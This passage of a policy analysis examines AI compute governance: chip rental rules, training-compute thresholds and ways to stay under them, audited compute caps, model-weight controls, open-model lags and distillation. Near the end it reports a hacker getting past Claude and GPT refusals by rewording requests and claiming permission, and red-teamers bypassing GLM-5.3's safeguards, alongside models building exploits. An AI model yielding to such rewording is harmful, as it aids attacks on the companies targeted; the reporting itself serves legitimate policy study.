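The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil mainly targets smuggling. The data-centre provision applies everywhere, so Japan's absence from that list does not help Tencent.

Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt only if there are monthly reports on the chips. The exemption covers the big American cloud companies, which are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. They still need a licence under the data-centre provision if the chips will serve Chinese customers above the limit.

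The largest route left open is through data centres in the United States. Chinese companies can still legally build them and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026). Tan had predicted in May that a rule covering only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent American ones. Fear of surveillance may deter some, but those with nothing to hide from American intelligence, or no better choice, could use the same chips without any export. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this route, but the Senate would have to pass it and BIS would then have to write another rule.

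### Objections from providers and host countries

Cloud providers object mainly to the cost of checking customers. Most of that work would fall on them because BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware rules, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Tan reports a fear that the expense and lost business will push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, and that Southeast Asian countries might then adopt Chinese technical standards.

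This could matter in the long run, because analysts expect the market for data-centre space to grow 42% faster in Southeast Asia than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years. For now the threat is weak, because Huawei cannot make enough chips for its customers in China and so has few to offer a data centre in Malaysia.

Host countries have a different complaint, which is that they lose revenue and customers because a foreign law applies to data centres on their own soil. Tan expected particular friction with the Southeast Asian countries that host them. Those countries can also object to the threat of penalties in the new rule for countries that tolerate evasion. A government that wants both American chips and Chinese investment has to risk losing one of them.

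China can also retaliate. In 2025 it imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths, partly in response to American tariffs and partly because the United States had extended its export controls to subsidiaries with majority Chinese ownership. Both sides then suspended their measures for a year, but China still controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which American weapons makers depend. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the rule's release, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

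Supporters answer that a ban on selling chips makes little sense if the same buyers can rent them. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step".

### The first weeks

Companies reacted before any deadline had passed. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. The company then reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, although the rule lets some shipments already in transit finish by 21 December. Nanos and colleagues add that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to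 sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have paused loans for such projects.

SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If all of it were for B200s at the price Tencent agreed to pay, it would cover about 157,000 chips, or 390,000 H100e. That is more than a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies use remotely. The comparison is very rough, because contracts differ in length, some of the customers may not be Chinese, and much of the business was for computing not yet in use. Delayed contracts may also go ahead once the provider has a licence.

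Still, sellers and lenders seem to have pulled back further than the rule's text required. A bank can lend to another project rather than decide whether a tenant's computing falls just below 12,000,000 TPP. This caution could fade as lawyers learn what BIS will approve.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to adapt by training their models in China and running them abroad. This would take advantage of the rule being less effective at restricting scattered sites, and of Beijing's willingness to let in some H200s for training. But developers would then be doing their most demanding work on the chips that are hardest for Chinese companies to get.

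## Can a limit on training compute be met by using compute differently?

Export controls restrict chips, but several AI safety laws set thresholds for the number of operations (additions and multiplications) used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California's SB 53 of 2025 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

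Crossing either line is legal but brings duties. In Europe the developer has to assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. In California it has to publish a transparency report and tell the state about safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they involve death or serious injury. Avoiding these duties mostly saves a developer paperwork, so it has only a modest reason to stay under the line. It would have a much stronger reason under a ban on large training runs, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes.

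The American compute threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which inspired many later bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold.

Regulators would rather measure what a model can do, but tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore favor operations as an indirect measure of risk. Developers can count them objectively, and can do so before a dangerous ability appears. A common approximation is

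training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

Legislators closed some obvious gaps. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its abilities justify it. But neither California's total nor the EU's includes the operations a finished model uses to answer questions.

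### More computing per answer

A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers. A user can also run a model several times and take the most common answer. Both methods improve results by using more compute after training.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* on its R1 models gives a rough idea of how much a model improves when it uses more computing to answer a question. R1-Zero, one of these models, solved 77.9% of the problems from a hard American mathematics contest on a single attempt. When it made at least 16 attempts at each problem and the researchers took the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7%. So at least 16 times as much computing removed about two-fifths of the errors. Taking the most common answer works well in mathematics, where correct answers match, but is not much use for writing an essay.

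Training uses compute once, whereas longer reasoning uses extra compute for every answer. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 and makes up the difference by having it reason 30 times as long. If a normal answer takes 10^15 operations, each answer now takes an extra 2.9 × 10^16. The developer has saved 9 × 10^25 operations in training, which is enough for about 3 billion of the longer answers. A popular chatbot could give that many answers within weeks. A company that wants answers to a million hard research questions would stay far below that number, so substitution requires the least extra compute for a small group with a few valuable tasks.

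### Further training of an existing model

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The underlying model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train and solved 15.6% of the contest problems. Reinforcement learning added about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% more, and raised the score fivefold, although only on problems whose answers a computer can check.

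Capabilities in general have also grown faster since companies turned to this method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The acceleration came in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models rose and companies began to focus on reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that this method may have contributed, but other things changed too.

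The laws add the operations from both stages together if one company does both, but the total may matter less if a second company improves the first one's model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used about a ninth of that amount.

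Companies could also use reinforcement learning to get around a newer proposal. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies limit themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response by Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements, which would have to detect the improvement.

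### Training at several sites

Spreading a training run over several data centres makes it harder for outsiders to notice, but it does not reduce the number of operations, so a compute limit still applies. The difficulty of noticing matters because regulators in Europe and the United States have relied on developers to report their own totals, and none has an independent technical way to check them, as Ansari points out.

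Cloud companies could provide a partial check. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But researchers have shown this only for customers who were not trying to hide their training, and accuracy falls when a customer splits the training among providers. A provider can also add up each customer's chip-hours and raise an alarm as the total approaches a legal limit, but it cannot see the hours a customer buys from a competitor.

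Splitting a training run across distant sites has become more efficient. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model, INTELLECT-1, on chips on three continents, connected by the ordinary internet. Each site worked alone for a while before exchanging results, and the chips still spent 83% of their time computing, or 96% within the United States. Methods like this could weaken the American rule on remote access, which treats several data centres as one only if their operators have networked them closely.

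INTELLECT-1 was small, however. It had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of California's threshold. Much larger runs need fast private links between sites. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that a company could spread an enormous run over about two dozen American sites, but such a network would be hard to hide.

### Better algorithms

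Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that these improvements cut the number of operations needed by about a factor of six each year. The table applies that rate to a model that once took 10^26 operations to train. The last column gives the training time on 758 H100s, roughly the most that a data centre can provide to Chinese customers without triggering the November 2026 licence requirement. These times assume 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of the chips' peak speed.

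| Years later | Operations for the same result | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 5.3 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 11 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 54 days |

The model falls below the Californian threshold almost immediately and below the European one after about 15 months. The rental limit looks prohibitive for a model of this kind in the first year, but by the third year it would delay the customer by less than two months. To keep up, regulators would have to lower every such threshold by about 14% a month.

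Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Kaplan. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, adds that Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. These models therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, thinks its largest model is probably above it.

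Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for some earlier Claude models and now suspects about a quarter of that. He halved his estimate of the chips involved. The rest of the reduction is because he now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and a chip performs about half as many 16-bit operations in the same time. Unlike TPP, the legal totals don't adjust for this difference, so a developer can halve its count by switching from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers while using the same chip time. More importantly, even well-informed outsiders can be wrong by a factor of four, so their estimates are a poor check on what developers report.

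backslashN worries that monitoring large computing clusters will not stop anyone if dangerous models no longer need them. Nesov answers that it depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities take. If the strongest models still need around 10^26 operations even with the newest methods, which is a guess, then monitoring has some time left.

The factor of six may also be misleading for small runs. At that rate, five years of progress would let a single server with eight H100s reproduce the model in three and a half weeks. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains it could explain came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, and that progress for small models had been far slower than the usual estimates suggested. If so, better algorithms would help a large developer stay under 10^26 more than they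 would help someone with one server.

Experts disagree on whether the thresholds should rise or fall. Frontier training runs have been growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more developers. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 operations for this reason. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to regulate only the leading companies. But to cover every model above a certain level of danger, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower it whenever a model reached a known level of ability with fewer operations than before. The European Commission can change the European threshold without a new act of parliament, but the AI Act has no automatic formula for doing so.

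In the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators warned that models "behind the frontier" might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law. The state's latest recommendations, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include baseline standards for all AI developers.

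### Can researchers replace computing?

AI companies also use a lot of compute to test ideas before they train a model. If a government restricted this research compute, a company might hire more researchers to choose and design its experiments better. Whether that would work depends on how easily researchers can substitute for compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution between the two.

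Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from how computing per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their first calculation gave 2.58, which means that computing and labor replace each other easily. Their second gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that they hardly replace each other.

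The first version measures research compute by counting operations. The second counts experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The same history can support both answers, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an operation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Operations in one full-size experiment | 1 | 100 |
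| Price of one full-size experiment | 1 | 10 |
| Wage | 1 | 2 |
| Research operations per researcher | 1 | 100 |
| Full-size experiments per researcher | 1 | 1 |

Relative to wages, a computing operation has become 20 times cheaper, and companies now use 100 times as many per researcher. This implies an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of about 1.5. But a full-size experiment has become five times more expensive relative to wages, and companies still run just as many per researcher, which implies an elasticity of zero.

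The choice greatly affects how well a restriction would work. With the production function used earlier for sanctions, and equal weights on both inputs, a company with an elasticity of 2.58 could make up for losing 90% of its research computing by employing 2.5 times as many researchers, while for a company with an elasticity near zero, no number of researchers would be enough.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely. The second has a serious weakness in its data. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that this was always a third of their training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments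 never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Newer work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments, human labour and data among the possible bottlenecks in AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that compute for experiments could be a bottleneck but leaves it out of its model.

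AI systems now do part of the researchers' work, and they need computing power too. A company that replaces experiments with AI researchers is therefore moving chips from one use to another. A cap on experiments alone would allow this, but a cap on all computing for AI research would cover both uses.

### Reserving computing for a purpose

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead the work in a new Superalignment team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* later reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received close to 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

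Even a company that kept this promise could have done so with a fairly small share of its computing. The 20% referred to the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if its total grew tenfold, the promised amount would shrink to 2% of it. According to *Fortune*, staff did not know whether the promise meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. OpenAI did not publish how it allocated its chips, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people complained.

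Publication would help, but inspectors would still have to work out what each job was for. A chip does the same arithmetic in a safety experiment as in an experiment to make a model more capable. As with the firm that moved its own chips to military work, a company can fill the reserved share with work it would have done anyway. It can also relabel work. For example, serving customers may be counted as separate from training, even if the company trains its next model on their conversations.

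Larsen and Dean (2026), researchers at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, have tried to design a reservation that outsiders could check. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposes that at most 15% of computing go to making AI more capable, compared with 64% in its illustration of a company without a cap. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

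Each company would log every job with its owner, chip type, code and data. It would then sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would also describe about 30 projects, chosen at random from those the company had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the results. Compute used by AI systems doing capabilities research would count towards the cap, so a company could not avoid it by using AI systems as researchers instead of running experiments.

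On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They worry especially about computing outside the company's own records and about capabilities work labeled as something else. They think stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, still far below 64%.

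The answer depends largely on how the limit defines capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the most robust definition would include everything an AI company does. They want a narrower one so that companies can still use computing for safety research and customers, but they would count doubtful cases as capabilities work. This would count some harmless research too, which they consider a smaller mistake than missing disguised capabilities work.

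Companies have started to disclose some of this voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computing, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. The California recommendations go further and would give the state power to cap the use of AI in designing its successors. The state would face the same problem of telling one kind of research from another when enforcing such a cap.

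A cap set as a share of a company's computing also loosens as its total computing grows. A company that cut capabilities work from 64% of its computing to 15% would be using as much computing for that work as before once its total had grown 4.3-fold. If the total grew at the 2.6-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI found for the world's raw computing capacity, that would take about 18 months.

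## Does withholding model weights matter when others publish theirs?

Training improves a model's output by adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) calls the weights valuable intellectual property because the code around them is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct.

Copying published model weights costs almost nothing. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 43 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Running the model still requires chips, since the weights alone would fill the memory of four Nvidia H100s.

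A smuggler has to obtain and move every chip he supplies, but one leaked copy of a model's weights can supply everyone who has chips to run it. The owner still has the original and may not notice the leak. Publication is also permanent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer cannot withdraw a model, monitor its use or repair its safeguards once other people have the weights.

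### The American control on weights

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the American export control list, under the classification number ECCN 4E091. The control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10^26 operations. Exporting these weights to any country would have required a licence, with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). An exception let companies from the United States and some allied countries store their weights abroad in secure facilities.

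The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), shows that officials thought weights could leak easily. Any connection fast enough to transfer the weights out within six months had to be a narrow interface that security staff had reviewed. For a 320-gigabyte file, that threshold is about 20 kilobytes per second, roughly the rate at which a phone streams music.

The control did not apply to published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if training them took more than 10^26 operations, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had therefore already accepted that a foreign company that can download an equally good model loses little when an American company refuses to send it one.

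Under this design, the control on any closed model would have lasted only until somebody published a better one. The exemption made sense, because controlling a model with a public equal would have lost American companies business without denying anyone much. But it turned the ban into a delay that foreign competitors could shorten. A Chinese developer, for example, could have ended the control on an American model by publishing a better one. The control might also have missed some leading models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) lists a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, which is below the threshold.

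BIS gave up on enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the month compliance was due to begin, so nobody ever had to comply. The November 2026 rule on rented chips formally removed ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. Developers now decide for themselves whether to withhold their weights, and the effect of withholding them depends on how soon someone publishes an equivalent model.

### How far behind are open models?

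Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

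The lag is similar on other general measures. Edwards and Emberson found that open models trail closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Using data from the evaluation group METR, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours.

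Open models are further behind on some specialised work. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) combined results from several hacking tests and found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning with photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

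The longest estimate comes from *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong that covers 17 benchmarks. It measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score, such as 40%, to when an open model does. The lag was 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones.

### Why the estimates differ

Testers reached quite different conclusions even about a single model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) compared it with closed models on a general index. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, used its own evaluations. UK AISI gave it 70 short hacking tasks and had it attack simulated company networks.

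| Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Overall evaluation (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Attacks on simulated networks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 |

Open models may do better on public tests because their developers train on the questions or on similar ones. The LessWrong analysis suggests this, and also that the lag on real work is even longer. But private tests may exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through other hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' versions sometimes perform worse than the originals.

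The gap also depends on the date on which it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not changed. The estimates also leave out unreleased models, so the best open model may be further behind the best model in existence than any of these estimates.

Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking or growing. On yaroslavvb's index, it fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. The LessWrong analysis finds that it was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. The results differ partly because the tests differ, and a benchmark that separates the best models one year may be too easy the next.

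All of these numbers measure past lags. A company deciding whether to withhold a new model needs to know how soon an open model will match it, and past lags are only a rough guide to that.

### What a delay buys

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The model could find a flaw in software and build a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Anthropic gave selected security teams access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws.

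Less than five months later, Z.ai published a model with similar abilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) agreed in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that attackers now had access to models like Mythos Preview. Lee and Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months suggests GLM-5.3 may still have been somewhat weaker.

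Five months is valuable if defenders can use it. Suppose they repair half of the remaining flaws every *h* months, and an open equivalent arrives after *T* months. Then

share repaired in time = 1 − 0.5^(T/h)

| Time to repair half the flaws | Open equivalent after 3 months | After 5 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 3 months | 50% | 69% | 90% |
| 12 months | 16% | 25% | 44% |

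Lengthening the delay from three months to five adds 19 percentage points in the middle row but only 9 in each of the others, because quick repairers have nearly finished after three months and slow ones get little done even in five. Self-updating browsers may belong in the top row and hospital equipment in the bottom one.

A security fix protects users only once they install it, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into exploits that needed one click from the victim, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Finding 10,000 flaws can therefore help attackers too if the updates arrive slowly.

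Another closed model can also end the head start. By June, OpenAI had made its own hacking model more permissive, and that model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The article also notes that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos.

Z.ai tried a shorter version of staged access by giving selected security partners GLM-5.3 two weeks before publishing the weights. By the formula above, two weeks is enough to repair about a quarter of the flaws in the fastest case and a tenth in the middle one. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. If they do this with every new model, trusted defenders can keep a lead of several months, even though open models eventually match each one.

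A delay is less useful when nobody can use it to prepare. If a model helped people make a weapon that nobody could defend against, keeping its weights secret for five months would do little more than postpone the danger by five months.

The case for regional bans, in which a company refuses customers in a country such as China, is weaker. A banned customer in China can use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the best model on general tasks. That gap may hurt a company competing to build the best product, but most customers will hardly notice it. The ban also sends their money to Chinese developers. A ban may still be useful for stopping rivals from training their own models on the answers of the company's model.

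Smugglers and Chinese factories replace blocked chips a batch at a time, so the displacement rate for chips rises gradually. For a withheld model, the rate can stay near zero for months and then jump close to 1 on the day somebody publishes an equally capable one.

### Does the last increment matter?

Some security experts think withholding is already pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from criminals an "unwinnable battle" and would rather put the effort into securing computers. He cites a young man in Ethiopia who was not very skilled but broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often giving them only vague instructions. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a local computer.

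Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminal groups need help with many ordinary tasks, so a fairly good model they can run privately may be more useful to them than an excellent one they cannot get.

The opposing view is that the hardest tasks are the ones that matter, and that open models fail at them. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested the open model on 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. The best closed models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3's general benchmark scores had alarmed American officials that same month. An open model can nearly match closed models on average and still fall far short on the task that a restriction is meant to prevent.

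Withholding weights protected a real capability gap, but only briefly. GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits on its own, arrived about a month after Kimi K3's weights were due out.

Open models are also less reliable than closed ones. The newsletter Interconnects finds that they handle long tasks less well and need restarting more often. In the test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best closed model completed it in 7 of 10. An attacker with a 10% chance per attempt needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker with a 70% chance per attempt needs only two.

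An attacker who faces no penalty for failing can make up for a model's low reliability by trying again. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a well-guarded network, the first failed attempt could alert the defenders, so the more reliable model would be much more useful.

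Closed models also have stronger safeguards, though the difference is smaller than closed developers suggest. Fasano and colleagues, whose employer sells Claude, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. But in more than 1,000 sessions, the two closed models flagged only ten of the Ethiopian hacker's requests, and he got round the refusals by rewording his requests and insisting that he had permission. A closed developer can at least ban such a user after discovering him, but nobody can ban someone from running a downloaded model.

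Defenders can also download open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

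The marginal-risk argument is strongest for a company when an equally capable model is already public, but it does not excuse whoever publishes first. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking, so its release gave attackers whatever capability it had beyond the previous best open model. If each developer publishes because a rival soon will, each can call its own contribution small, even though together they have removed the delay that withholding would have created. The American government's voluntary review of new models for hacking risk reportedly covers only closed models, so it omits open releases, which cannot be reversed.

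## Can a rival rebuild a model from its answers?

A company that keeps a model's weights secret usually still sells the model's answers. A rival can collect those answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. In this process, called distillation, the original model is the teacher and the rival's model is the student. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so it can learn only the skills that show in the answers.

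### Learning from probabilities and from text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described the original method in 2015. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. In the original method the student sees all of the teacher's probabilities, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

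loss = −T² × Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

The sum covers every token v, where p(v) is the teacher's probability and q(v) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two match. Both models divide their scores by the "temperature" T before computing probabilities, so a T above 1 gives unlikely tokens more weight. The factor T² keeps the training steps about the same size when T changes.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and only three words are possible.

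| Next word | Teacher (T = 1) | Teacher (T = 2) | Student (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Sydney | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At T = 1 the loss is 0.60, and it would fall to 0.38 if the student matched the teacher exactly. From the teacher's probabilities, the student learns which wrong answers are nearly right as well as which answer is right.

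A paying customer normally sees only the text. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this rules out the original method, because sellers do not reveal the probabilities it needs. A customer who sees "Canberra" trains a model on that one word, with a loss of −ln(0.60) = 0.51. Over thousands of repeats, "Sydney" would appear about 8% of the time, and the average loss would come to the same 0.60. Text can therefore convey the same information as a list of probabilities, but it takes many answers to do so. The difference is much larger for real models, which choose among 100,000 tokens or more.

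### What a company saves by buying answers

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), many leading developers now train several specialist models and distil them into one, because it is hard to train a single model to be good at everything. A student model can outperform its teacher. Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which Lambert credits largely to good distillation from internal versions of Opus.

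A company can save money on training data by collecting it from someone else's model. American developers pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have human experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, calls this distilling from humans and says that distilling from a model is vastly cheaper for much the same quality. Saved answers can also be reused. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages for training Alibaba's Qwen.

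A teacher model can also replace some skilled work, for instance by grading a student model's attempts or planning how several AI agents should divide a programming job.

Buying answers also saves chips, though this is less obvious. Lambert's team used millions of chip-hours to make training material for Olmo 3. A company that buys answers has the seller's chips do this work and pays by usage. For a Chinese developer with money but not enough chips, this is one of the few ways to get more computing. Even with enough chips, the developer would first need a model good enough to write the answers.

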